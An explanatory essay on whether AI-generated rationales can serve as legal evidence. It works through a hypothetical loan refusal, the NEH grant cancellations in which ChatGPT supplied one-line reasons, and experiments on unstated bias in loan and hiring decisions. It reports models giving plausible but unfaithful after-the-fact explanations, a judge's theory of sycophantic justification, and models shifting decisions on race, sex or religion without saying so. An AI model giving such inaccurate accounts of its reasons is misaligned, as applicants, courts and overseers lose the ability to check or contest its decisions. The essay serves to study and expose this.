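# Model-generated rationales as evidence in legal disputes over automated decisions

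## What a model-written rationale is, and what it could be evidence of

A model-written rationale is text that an AI model generates to explain a decision it made or helped make. Lenders, employers, insurers and public agencies use AI models to sort applications and sometimes to decide them, and a model that returns "decline" can also return a paragraph of reasons. Experiments on language models have found that such reasons can omit a factor that influenced the answer. So if an applicant complains or sues, it is unclear what a court or regulator should conclude from the rationale, even though it may be the best evidence available.

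Suppose a roofer named Walter Briggs asks an online lender for $18,000 to replace his van. His application contains his income ($4,600 a month before tax), his existing debt payments ($1,932 a month), his employer, his address and a year of bank transactions. A large language model, software that produces text one word fragment at a time, processes the application and returns "decline", followed by two sentences: "Debt-to-income ratio too high. Existing obligations leave limited capacity for further borrowing." Twelve seconds later, a loan officer clicks "confirm". The letter Briggs receives gives only the first sentence as the reason.

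Briggs does the sum and gets 42 percent. The lender's written policy sets a limit of 40, with room for exceptions. He then learns that a workmate on the same pay, with slightly larger debts and an address across the river, got a loan. Briggs complains to a regulator and later sues. He claims that the lender refused him because of where he lives, and that his address stood in for his race.

The lender will rely on the sentence about debt, and Briggs will call it a cover story. Deciding who is right requires finding out how the model produced the sentence.

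### Four texts that look the same on the page

The model may have written the sentence as part of a chain of thought, the working text that many language models produce before they give an answer. Such text could have influenced the answer, though it didn't necessarily do so, because a language model computes each new fragment from all the text before it. A line about debt that precedes the word "decline" is therefore part of the input to "decline". The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarising a paper by Yoshua Bengio and other AI researchers, describes models that settle on an answer early and fit the reasoning to it afterwards. Other models correct a slip internally but leave the written steps uncorrected, so a reader who followed the steps literally would get a different result. The researchers suggest deleting or paraphrasing individual steps and checking whether the answer changes. This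 can identify steps that didn't affect the answer, but it can't detect a consideration that the model never wrote down, and Briggs's whole allegation is that the model relied on one.

The lender's software may instead have asked for reasons after the model had answered. In that case, the reasons played no part in producing the answer "decline". The model had the application and its own answer, and its task was to write something consistent with both. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) counts this arrangement among the weaker alternatives that a researcher must rule out before crediting a model with an explanation. Wang writes about models that account for human choices, but the same logic applies here. In Briggs's file the reasons appear below the answer, which suggests that they were written second, but software can display text in any order. The raw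 output log would show which came first.

A lender might also use a conventional scoring model to make the decision and a separate language model to draft the letter. The drafting model receives the application and the outcome but has no access to the inside of the scoring model, and its text plays no part in the score. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, considered an earlier version of this set-up, in which a text generator had learned from written explanations, and found that nothing guaranteed its text would match the decision process. Wang describes the pairing as a successful predictor followed by "a persuasive narrator".

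In the remaining case, a feature attribution method such as SHAP gives each input a numerical share of a model's output, and a template turns the largest unfavourable share into a sentence. If the debt ratio gets 31 percent of the push towards refusal and the address gets 29, the template mentions only the debt ratio. That sentence didn't influence the score, because the method runs after the model has produced the score. Unlike the drafting model's rationale, it comes from calculations on the model that decided, but its value as evidence depends on the method. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) notes that LIME, an early attribution technique, often gives convincing explanations that misrepresent what the model does.

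"The decision" can mean either the model's answer or what the lender did next. Reasons that come after the model's answer can't have shaped it, but they could have shaped what the lender did if the loan officer read them before clicking "confirm". Twelve seconds is enough time to read two short sentences, but probably not to check them.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two properties that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it correctly describes what produced the decision. An explanation can have either property without the other.

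Suppose an expert resubmits Briggs's application to the same model with only the address changed, and the model approves it. The sentence about debt is then plausible, because his debt ratio was 42 percent against a limit of 40, but it is not faithful, because it omits a factor that decided the case. If a lower debt ratio would also have got him the loan, then debt was one of the causes, and the sentence is incomplete rather than simply false.

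If a quirk of training makes the model refuse any file in which the employer's name is in capital letters, and the model writes "declined because the employer's name is in capitals", its explanation is faithful. Few people would believe it, though, and the lender's staff might well delete it as a malfunction.

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that even a correct explanation can be unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion in a different way. Briggs's ratio really is over the limit, but verifying that would not show why the model turned him down.

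*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes language models' accounts of themselves as "plausible by default" and suggests that training on human ratings may work against faithfulness. This could happen because a rater can tell whether a reason sounds right but usually can't tell whether it was the one the model acted on. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still assess faithfulness through proxies rather than directly, and these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. Two competent experts could therefore test the lender's model and disagree about the sentence about debt without either having made a mistake.

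A plausible but unfaithful explanation is a more serious problem in a legal setting. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They suggest that this may be the worst case, since an implausible explanation would at least put the judge on guard.

### The human parallel

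A lender could fairly reply that human loan officers aren't reliable about their own reasons either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which interviewers posing as consumer researchers in a store asked 52 passers-by to choose the best-quality pair from four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

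Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people give reasons for a choice by consulting a theory about what would cause such a choice, rather than a memory of what did. Fabric quality is a plausible cause of preferring some stockings, but their place on the table isn't. People will therefore often be right, namely when the real cause is noticeable and is one that anyone would think of. If models go wrong in a similar way (and a study of shoppers can't prove that they do), "debt-to-income ratio too high" will be correct for many refusals, because debt is often the real reason. It will be wrong when the cause is something nobody would expect or admit to, which is what Briggs alleges happened here.

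The study has weak points, some of which the paper lists. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Position may also have been only a necessary condition, with some other feature that the shoppers did mention mattering more. A recent philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics have confused the psychological causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. That may answer the sceptics about introspection, but it does little for the lender, because a court hearing a discrimination claim wants to know about causes.

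The model also has an advantage over the shopper as a source of evidence, because an expert can submit Briggs's file to the same model a thousand times, provided that the lender has kept both. An interviewer cannot wipe the shopper's memory and have her choose again with the stockings in a new order.

### Four uses for one sentence

Whether the debt sentence is good evidence depends on what someone uses it to prove. It could be evidence of at least four things: how the lender made the decision (process), what the lender acted on (reliance), which factors produced the result (cause), and whether the refusal was justified (merit).

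The sentence is strong evidence of reliance. The lender took it from the model's output and sent it to Briggs over its own name as the reason for its decision. If the lender's lawyers later argue that the true ground was a gap in his employment, the letter counts against them, whatever happened inside the model. Courts already have AI records in evidence for comparable purposes. In Fortis Advisors v. Krafton, the Delaware Court of Chancery had AI chat logs in evidence in a dispute over whether a company had tried to avoid payments it owed under a contract. *Prompts and Production* (2026), by the law firm Blakes, concludes from the early cases that prompts and AI-generated discussions may help prove a party's actions or intentions. Such proof doesn't require the chatbot to have explained itself faithfully, because it concerns what people did and wanted.

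The same sentence is weak evidence of what caused the refusal. A model writing plausible reasons would produce it whether the refusal was based on debt or on the address, so it does little to show which was the cause. The approval after a change of address would be much stronger evidence.

As evidence of how the decision was made, the sentence alone suggests only that somebody or something compared debts with income. The records around it are more useful. If a log gave the model's version, the instructions it received and the times of the answer and the click, a regulator could establish that a language model processed the file and that a human spent at most twelve seconds on the output.

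The rationale's merit depends on the payslips. Suppose the model overlooked $1,400 a month that Briggs earns from weekend work. His income is actually $6,000 a month and his debt ratio about 32 percent, which is comfortably within the policy. The model may still have refused him because of the mistaken 42 percent. In that case, the debt sentence is faithful and the lender relied on it, but it is wrong. Briggs would have a strong complaint about accuracy and would not need the discrimination claim.

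Wang proposes that models should get credit for "the strongest claim their evidence warrants, and no stronger". A lawyer could apply the same standard to each of the four uses by asking what else would have to be true for the sentence to support it.

### Discovery, admissibility and weight

Such a sentence can succeed or fail at three separate points in US procedure. One is discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records. The federal provision, *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, covers any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, even if it would be inadmissible at trial. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a federal court in New York applied that ordinary test to two requests for AI logs and reached opposite results. *Discoverability of AI Data*, from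 the Clark County Bar Association, reports that the court ordered OpenAI to produce output logs and affirmed the order in January 2026 after overruling an objection. The court had earlier refused to make the New York Times hand over records of its own AI use, which would have required more than 1,300 hours to review some 80,000 entries. *Is AI Generated Content Discoverable* (K&L Gates, 2026) adds that the court found the link between those records and the issues too weak. Briggs wants one file and its log, which bear directly on his claim, so he should get them if they exist.

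An item is admissible if a court may consider it as evidence. Under the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, as the House Judiciary Committee printed them in 2025, the judge decides admissibility, and the relevance threshold is low. An item need only have "any tendency" to make a fact that matters more or less probable. The judge may still exclude it under Rule 403 if a danger such as misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. A fluent explanation that may not be faithful is open to that objection. Rule 105 allows a compromise that suits the four uses well. When an item is admissible for one purpose but not another, the court must, if a party asks in time, limit it to the permitted purpose and instruct the jury accordingly. A judge could admit the debt sentence to prove what the lender told Briggs, and tell the jury not to treat it as proof of what produced the model's output.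 Other rules also apply, and there is an ongoing dispute over whether machine output should have to pass its own reliability test.

Weight is how much a piece of evidence should count once a court considers it. The jury decides this, or the judge if there is no jury. Rule 104(e) preserves each party's right to introduce evidence about the weight or credibility of other evidence, so if the court admits the sentence about debt, Briggs can respond with testimony from the expert who changed the address.

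None of this helps the applicant if the lender deleted the output the day after the refusal. This raises the questions of whether lenders, and everyone else who refuses people by machine, should keep the rationales, and what a court or regulator may infer from those that survive. Doubts about faithfulness weaken the debt sentence as evidence of cause but not as evidence of reliance, so they don't show that rationales aren't worth storing.

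## The humanities grants: ChatGPT's reasons before a US federal court

In April 2025 US officials cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants, worth over $100 million, after a review in which ChatGPT wrote one-line reasons for flagging many of them. The grantees sued and obtained ChatGPT's reasons in discovery. On May 7, 2026 Judge McMahon, a federal district judge in New York, ruled the cancellations unlawful in American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities, which she had joined with a class action by the Authors Guild. In her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, she quoted dozens of the reasons and drew several conclusions from them, some much better supported than others.

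### One prompt for every grant

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, has funded scholarship, museums and archives since 1965, normally after expert panels have reviewed each application. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated each grant from the previous four years as having a high, medium or low connection to DEI, or "N/A" if they found none. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two employees of the president's new cost-cutting office, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), then took over the review. Neither had experience in making grants or judging humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and had made lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

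Fox used ChatGPT to review the grants that NEH staff had marked "N/A". He submitted each grant's short description from a spreadsheet with the same prompt: "Does the following relate at all to DEI ..." He did not define DEI, and the government later admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh looked at the grant applications.

Fox pasted ChatGPT's replies word for word into the spreadsheets that DOGE used to pick grants for termination. One column held "Yes" or "No", and another was headed "DEI Rationale". By McMahon's count, DOGE ended 1,057 grants because this process marked them as DEI.

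### Plastics, Moses and flap books

One of the grants was for a history called "How the City Became Plastic", about how plastics companies persuaded American cities to rewrite their building codes and waste programmes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered yes. It wrote that the description "highlights how the plastics industry influenced municipal government officials to favor plastics", mentioned the effect on waste management, and added the tag "#DEI". This is a fair summary of the project, but it has no connection with diversity, equity or inclusion and doesn't explain why the model answered yes. The reply also exceeded the length limit, at about 175 characters.

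Another project aimed to recover damaged ancient writings, including the Book of Jubilees, that are traditionally attributed to Moses but are not in the Hebrew Bible. The work was technical and involved photographing the manuscripts at many wavelengths of light to reveal lost text. ChatGPT's one-sentence rationale linked the project to "Jewish thought". This rationale is easier to believe than the plastics one, because a model that treats any mention of a minority as a sign of DEI would answer yes to such a description. It is also worse for the government, because it ties the cancellation to a religion and a people.

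The third grant went to a medical history library at the University of Minnesota. The library wanted to find a way to digitise flap books, which have paper parts that readers lift, so that the flaps would still work on a screen. According to ChatGPT, the project would address a gap in digitisation practice, "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". The gap was in how to digitise paper flaps, but ChatGPT's wording made it sound like a gap in who gets included. Because the rationale misdescribes the project, it fails as evidence of merit.

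Michael McDonald, then NEH's acting chairman, received the spreadsheets without knowing that ChatGPT had written the rationales. When lawyers questioned him under oath, he said he didn't consider AI a suitable tool for choosing which grants to end. They showed him examples, and he conceded that some of the rationales were inadequate or irrational, or made no sense. He agreed that the flap book rationale "mischaracterizes the grant".

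McDonald, the head of the agency, had also noticed at the time that some of the rationales did not support termination. On April 1, 2025, the day before Fox carried out most of the terminations, McDonald emailed him to say that DOGE should spare any grant whose rationale made clear that it had no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation, and the grants ended.

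### The answer came before the reason

Because of Fox's last instruction, ChatGPT wrote "Yes." before it began its explanation. The rationales are therefore post-hoc explanations of the model's answer, as is the debt sentence in Walter Briggs's loan file if the model wrote that sentence after its answer.

McMahon does not identify the version of ChatGPT, and by early 2025 some versions wrote a hidden chain of thought before the visible reply. If Fox used one of those, some reasoning may have preceded the "Yes", but the line in the spreadsheet would still be a very short account of that reasoning, written afterward.

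The rationales could have shaped DOGE's own decision, because Fox had them before the final termination list went out. It's unclear whether the officials relied on the explanations or only on the "Yes" that came before them. McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had checked whether any rationale made sense.

McMahon offered a theory of why ChatGPT produced so many bad reasons. She thought it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from DOGE's repeated requests that the two men wanted grounds for ending grants, and had supplied rationales to satisfy that "perceived demand". AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, and it is a well-known fault of chatbots. But she based her theory on the general reputation of such tools and the poor quality of the text. The opinion mentions no expert evidence on the point and no attempt to run the descriptions again.

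The facts in the opinion fit other explanations as well. ChatGPT sometimes answered "No", so it wasn't agreeing to everything. Fox had asked whether a project related "at all" to DEI, which he left undefined, and a model with no tendency to please could still answer yes to that question about many history projects. The theory also assumes that ChatGPT could see a pattern in the requests. A model normally has access only to the current conversation, and McMahon doesn't say whether Fox used one conversation or more than a thousand. Someone could have given the model the same descriptions with a definition of DEI and a neutrally worded question, then counted how many of the yes answers changed. The plaintiffs didn't need to, because their case did not depend on why ChatGPT answered as it did.

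### What the court used the text to prove

The rationales were strong evidence of how the decisions were made. Together with the prompt and the spreadsheets, they showed that DOGE had sorted grants by asking ChatGPT a yes-or-no question about a short description of each one, whereas NEH would have used expert reviewers. They also helped show who was in charge. McDonald's name was on the termination letters, and he testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon rejected this because Fox had prepared the lists, generated the rationales, overruled McDonald's objections and sent the letters himself.

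ChatGPT's rationales were equally good evidence of reliance whether or not they accurately described how it reached its answers. Fox copied their text into the working lists, and Cavanaugh agreed under oath that a grant related to DEI couldn't go on the list of grants to keep. The government also admitted that it ended these grants because of their perceived connection to DEI.

McMahon examined the DEI labels on grants for a whaling museum, old radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra and a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and observed that the Dutch settlers there "were most assuredly not a historically marginalized group". But she held that the main claims did not depend on whether the labels were accurate. The government had argued that the court could not treat the grantees as one class, because someone would have to check whether each grant's label was right. She replied that the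 label itself caused the injury, because DOGE marked every grant with that label for termination, whether or not it was correct.

The weakness of the reasons did matter in McMahon's fallback argument on equal protection. The government said that it was rewarding merit and cutting waste, and asked for rational basis review, the most lenient constitutional test. She held that the cancellations would fail even that test, because nothing connected the labels with merit or waste. The plaintiffs had also claimed that the government acted arbitrarily under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies must act, but she did not decide that claim.

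McMahon's treatment of cause is the hardest part to defend. In the equal protection section, she wrote that each rationale "explained why it answered 'Yes'". She added that in hundreds of instances the text made clear that ChatGPT had marked a grant "solely because" it involved a particular race, gender or other protected trait. Her main example is a documentary about the Colfax Massacre of Black Americans during Reconstruction. ChatGPT's rationale was that the film "explores a historical event that significantly impacted Black civil rights".

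That inference treats a post-hoc explanation as faithful. It may well be right about the Colfax film, where race is central to the description and an obvious possible cause. But the rationale can't establish that the answer was based "solely" on race. ChatGPT wrote it after the answer, and Fox had asked for fewer than 120 characters, which leaves room for about one reason. If other features of the description had also pushed the model towards "Yes", the rationale would probably have looked the same.

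The opinion describes two grants for projects involving veterans, and comparing ChatGPT's answers on them gives better evidence of what caused those answers than either rationale does alone. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a discussion series on the experiences of Chinese American veterans, and "No" for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read war literature. Its reason for the "No" was that the initiative "focuses on veterans", although the discussion series did too. The comparison is close to resubmitting Briggs's file with only the address changed, but it is weaker because the two descriptions differed in other ways too, such as the wars and the reading list.

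None of this puts the judgment in doubt on its own terms, because McMahon also had evidence about the humans. Fox had searched every description for his list of words, which included "Black, Indigenous, People of Color". When a lawyer asked him why the Colfax documentary was DEI, he said it was "focused on a singular race". With this testimony, the court didn't need ChatGPT to have described itself correctly. McMahon also decided the case by summary judgment, without a trial, because she found that the important facts were not in genuine dispute. A judge does not weigh conflicting evidence at that stage, so the case gives little guidance on how much weight a rationale should carry when the other side has a believable answer to it.

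### "The devil made me do it"

The government argued in its defence that any sorting by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing, not the officials', and that Fox had used the tool only to bring out the context in the descriptions. McMahon rejected this defence, comparing it to "The devil made me do it," the excuse used by the comedian Flip Wilson's character Geraldine Jones.

McMahon's reasons were practical. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers wholesale. Fox called ChatGPT's replies an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government's lawyers could name a grant where he had read a rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant for that reason. McMahon also pointed to the lawyers whom courts have punished for filing AI-generated briefs with invented citations. They could have blamed ChatGPT in the same way, but most apologised.

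She returned to the defence in the equal protection section, writing that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, they "are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". Fox had also admitted that he did nothing to ensure that ChatGPT's idea of DEI wouldn't discriminate by race. On this reasoning, an official who copies a model's answer without checking it has no better defence than one who wrote it.

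The rule concerns responsibility and does not require the rationale to be faithful. This is sensible, because if the government could escape responsibility by showing that ChatGPT's stated reason was not its real one, officials would be safer using less reliable tools. The rule leaves open what would have happened if Fox had reviewed the answers properly and rejected half. The answers he kept would presumably still have been the government's own, but he could have argued more credibly that he had used his judgement.

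### Records that arrived late

The grantees did not know about ChatGPT's role when they sued. One version of the termination letter, which McMahon reproduces in full, said that their grant "no longer effectuates the agency's needs and priorities" and that NEH was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda. It did not mention DEI or any AI tool. McMahon had no information about the tool when she temporarily suspended the terminations in July 2025.

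In a challenge to a federal agency's decision, the agency normally has to give the court the administrative record, which is the material its decision-makers considered. The government produced 27 documents, which did not show how the grants were selected and contained nothing about keyword searches or generative AI. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online case summary, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon ordered the government in December 2025 to hand over DOGE's material as well, including a shared spreadsheet central to the review. The government produced about 3,700 more documents in January 2026 but withheld another 96 as privileged. In February, McMahon ordered it to produce those too.

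This second production, together with the testimony, revealed the prompt and the rationales. McMahon sharply criticized the delay, writing that the government had not made a good-faith search and that the court had received false assurances that the first record was complete. She said that without the missing material she could not have told whether the agency's stated justifications matched how it had actually decided. On the letters alone, the case would have been about an agency with new priorities, rather than an official who, as the spreadsheets showed, had asked a chatbot more than a thousand times whether a project had anything to do with DEI.

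The plaintiffs also asked for penalties over lost messages that officials had exchanged on Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically. McMahon assumed for the sake of argument that the officials should have kept the messages, but she refused to impose penalties because the plaintiffs had not proved any intent to deprive them of evidence. She also found that the loss had not hurt them, since the existing record was "damning enough". The government therefore avoided a penalty partly because the spreadsheets survived. If they had been lost too, the plaintiffs would have had a much stronger argument that the loss had harmed their case.

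### The judgment and the appeal

McMahon ruled for the grantees on three grounds. The first is that DOGE acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. Congress gave authority over NEH grants to the agency's chairperson, not to DOGE, and an executive order can't give DOGE that authority.

The second ground is the First Amendment's protection of free speech. NEH grants fund the speech of scholars and institutions, not the government's own message, so officials may not end a grant because they dislike the viewpoint they see in it. McMahon found that they had done this with the grants marked as DEI. She also found that canceling grants for their association with the Biden administration was a separate violation. The third ground is the guarantee of equal protection that courts read into the Fifth Amendment. She held that DOGE had used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual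 orientation to choose which grants to end, without a constitutionally adequate justification.

The judge declared the terminations void, told the government to withdraw the letters, and permanently barred it from ending the same grants again on the same or similar grounds. She did not order immediate payment, because claims for money due under a contract with the federal government generally belong in the Court of Federal Claims, and she took care not to intrude on its jurisdiction.

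The government appealed on July 6, 2026 to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse page on the case, last updated August 27, lists no stay of the judgment and no decision on the appeal. The Authors Guild plaintiffs had asked the court to set aside 15 percent of the grant money for a possible award of lawyers' fees. On August 5 McMahon allowed 2.5 percent, partly because money held back could not fund the work that NEH had approved.

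### From a government agency to a private lender

Briggs could not rely on this judgment alone against his lender. The First and Fifth Amendments restrain the government, and a private company doesn't need an act of Congress to turn down a loan application, a job application or an insurance claim. Legal claims against such companies usually rest on statutes and contracts, which have their own tests for discrimination and rules about who is responsible. McMahon confined her rule about AI-generated classifications to "constitutional purposes". Her decision is also that of a single trial judge, so other courts are free to reject it, and the Second Circuit may reverse it.

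Her reasoning about responsibility could still persuade a court in a private case, because such cases often involve similar facts. A lender also chooses the model, writes the instructions and sends out the resulting sentence under its own name. The loan officer who clicked "confirm" after twelve seconds did about as much checking as Fox. A bank seems to have no better grounds than the government for blaming the model.

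Causation could be harder for a private plaintiff to prove. DOGE also ended several hundred grants that were not marked as DEI, and it spared only about 40 from the Biden years, so many of the marked grants would probably have been cancelled even if ChatGPT had answered "No". This did not help the government, because McMahon held that cancelling grants for being Biden-era was also unconstitutional. A lender, however, might have a lawful second reason. If Briggs had to prove that his application would have succeeded but for his address, the lender could reply that it would have rejected him anyway because of his debt ratio.

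The biggest difference is what the text contains. Fox put the suspect criterion into the prompt, ChatGPT repeated it in the rationales, and Fox then defended it under oath. The rationales were close to a confession, and the court hardly needed to ask whether there was another reason behind them. Briggs has a sentence about debt and suspects that the real reason for his refusal was where he lives. If a court read that sentence as McMahon read the one about the Colfax documentary, as an explanation of why the model answered as it did, it would find that Briggs was refused because of his debts, and the lender would win.

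## Loan and hiring experiments: factors that change the decision but not the stated reasons

Language models sometimes change a decision because of an applicant's race, sex, religion or writing style without mentioning that factor in their stated reasons. The fullest evidence comes from Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), who tested seven models on loan, job and university applications in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They call a factor that affects decisions but goes unmentioned an unverbalized bias. They use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair.

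The models in this study wrote a chain of thought before each decision, so their rationales had a better chance of being faithful than the reasons ChatGPT gave for the humanities grants after it had answered.

### How the experiment worked

Arcuschin and colleagues started with 2,500 synthetic loan applications, 1,336 résumés for a software engineering job and 1,500 synthetic university applications. They sorted each set into ten groups of similar files and gave three files from each group to a language model that had no access to the decisions under study. The model listed features that might sway a biased evaluator.

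A second language model rewrote the applications into pairs meant to differ in only one feature. To vary the applicant's sex, for example, it changed "Neil" to "Neila" or swapped the pronouns at the top of a résumé. Another model checked the rewrites for unintended differences, and this check removed 42 percent of the candidate features.

The model under test then decided each version of each application once. The seven models, all from 2025, were Google's Gemma 3 (in two sizes) and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

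Another model checked whether either set of reasoning cited the feature as a reason for the decision. Repeating the applicant's religion in a summary of the file did not count as citing it, but stating that religion was "not a factor" did.

The researchers reported a feature only if changing it flipped decisions in one direction more often than in the other, by more than chance would explain, and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30 percent of the flipped pairs. They ignored the reasoning in pairs where the decision stayed the same, because those pairs give no sign that the feature had any influence.

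The 30 percent threshold is lenient, since religion would still count as unmentioned if a model cited it in a quarter of the flipped pairs. But only about 8 percent of features had citation rates between 20 and 40 percent, so a somewhat different threshold would have changed few results.

### McNemar's test

The researchers used McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no outcomes that dates from 1947, to decide whether the flips were more than chance. Suppose a model decides 100 pairs of loan applications that are identical except that one version mentions a church and the other a mosque. It approves both versions in 60 pairs and refuses both in 28. Those 88 pairs are not used in the test. In the other 12 pairs, the decision flips. The model approves only the church version in 9 and only the mosque version in 3.

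If religion made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Twelve tosses produce a split of 9 to 3, or a more uneven one, about 15 percent of the time, which is too often to conclude that religion made a difference. With 1,000 pairs and the same proportions, the split would be 90 to 30, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven less than once in ten million attempts.

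The usual formula squares the difference between the two counts and divides the result by the total number of flips. It gives (9 − 3)² / 12 = 3 for the small sample and (90 − 30)² / 120 = 30 for the large one. Results above 3.84 occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. The effect is 6 percentage points in both samples (6 out of 100 and 60 out of 1,000).

The test also accounts for randomness in the models' answers. Arcuschin and colleagues ran the models on settings that allow different answers to the same file, so some pairs would have flipped even if the two files had been identical. Random flips go in both directions about equally and largely cancel out. The test can therefore show that a feature shifts decisions across many files, but not that it caused any particular flip.

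Testing many features also produces false positives, since one in twenty features with no effect will pass a 5 percent test by luck. The researchers typically tested between 30 and 190 features per model, so they divided the 5 percent threshold by that number, which lowered it to roughly 0.03 to 0.16 percent for each feature.

### One debt ratio, two descriptions

Claude Sonnet 4 assessed 2,500 pairs of loan applications. The two versions in each pair differed in a sentence about religious affiliation, and the model approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often. If chance alone determined which version the model favoured, a split this uneven would occur about once in a million attempts. These figures imply that the two versions received different decisions in about 350 pairs, with some 220 favouring the minority religion and 130 going against it. The model cited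 religion in 12.4 percent of these differing pairs.

Arcuschin and colleagues print the reasoning from one such pair. The finances were identical, including the debt-to-income ratio, and neither rationale cited religion. The model treated the ratio as an insurmountable concern when refusing the loan, but when approving it, wrote that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

The refusal in that pair closely resembles the sentence in Briggs's file. A regulator who saw only that refusal could check the ratio, find it correct and close the case. The inconsistency is visible only when the refusal is compared with the other version, which no real applicant has.

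The same model also reached opposite decisions on two versions of an application from a 55-year-old janitor who reported an income of $156,564 and requested $115,486 for a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model refused the loan, citing possible fraud and an income "exceptionally high for a janitor". When it described him as African American, the model approved the loan, citing a "strong income level". The suspicion of fraud is reasonable on its own. Across 1,490 pairs, the model approved the minority version 6 percentage points more often, and it cited ethnicity in 1.7 percent of the pairs where the decision changed.

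These pairs illustrate the effect but can't prove it. If about 130 pairs flipped against the minority religion, a similar number may have flipped in its favour by chance, and the printed pair could be one of them. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 95 percent interval for religion is 0.4 to 7.0 points, and for a third of the researchers' 52 reported effects the interval includes zero. The researchers calculated the intervals with a method for two separate groups, which ignores the pairing and probably overstates the uncertainty.

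A more serious weakness is that the rewrites sometimes changed more than one thing. Gemma 3 27B's approval rate was 4.4 points higher for loan applications in formal English than for casual ones. In the printed example, the casual applicant wants "a nice vacation", while the formal applicant wants a holiday that will allow "my family and me to recharge". The formal version also mentions a family, which might matter to a loan officer. The pairs that differ only in a name, a pronoun or one word for ethnicity are less open to this objection.

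The method did well in tests where the researchers knew the right answer. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour a particular feature and hide this in its reasoning, and the method caught 34 of 40 such hidden preferences. When they told the model to state its preference openly, the method never reported it as hidden.

### Hiring: small effects that favoured women and Black applicants

In the hiring task, five of the seven models favoured women without citing sex, by 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points depending on the model and how the rewrite signalled sex. Five models favoured candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans, by 2.7 to 5.1 points. QwQ-32B also favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, by 4 points, although the job didn't require Spanish.

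Across all three tasks, every unmentioned effect of sex favoured women, and every unmentioned effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training against discrimination may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this. Briggs alleges the opposite effect. The study doesn't support his allegation, but it shows that a rationale like his could conceal such an effect. US discrimination law also protects men and white applicants, so the effects in the study could lead to claims too.

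Other experiments show that the direction of bias varies. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five older models 2,484 résumés in male and female versions with identical work history, education and skills. Every model estimated a higher salary for the male version, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent. Part of that gap came from adjectives, such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that only one of fourteen models favoured names associated with white applicants, and that model also favoured male names. The loan test in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found no significant difference in approval between typically Black and typically white names. Neither applicants nor lenders can therefore assume that a result from one model applies to another.

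The closest match to Briggs's complaint is *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit that used real US mortgage applications. It found that the racial make-up of a neighbourhood could influence a model's decisions even when race played no direct part. Applicants from majority-minority neighbourhoods could also receive the reason "Other" more often, which gives them nothing to check or contest. Instructions to avoid bias didn't reliably help. When given such instructions, one model gave these applicants fewer specific reasons and more "Other", and another began to attribute credit problems to them.

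### How often the models did cite the factor

The models cited most of the features the researchers tried. Of the features they excluded from the reported effects, the researchers dropped 83 percent because the model cited them too often and 17 percent because their influence was not significant.

The model usually cited factors that had large effects on its decisions. Moving a job candidate's address from a distant country to the employer's city raised the interview rate by 20 points, and the model cited location in every pair where the decision changed. Stating a willingness to learn raised the rate by 18 points, and the model always cited that too. On the loan task, 107 features significantly influenced the decisions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model that the researchers tested separately. It cited 104 of them more than 30 percent of the time.

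A rationale that cites debt, income and credit history gives the lender some support, because those factors probably did matter. But more than 80 percent of the 52 unmentioned effects concerned sex, race, ethnicity or religion, which discrimination law covers. A model proposed the features to test, and the researchers had told it to pay special attention to protected traits, which explains some of this concentration. Several of the 52 effects also come from testing the same trait in slightly different ways.

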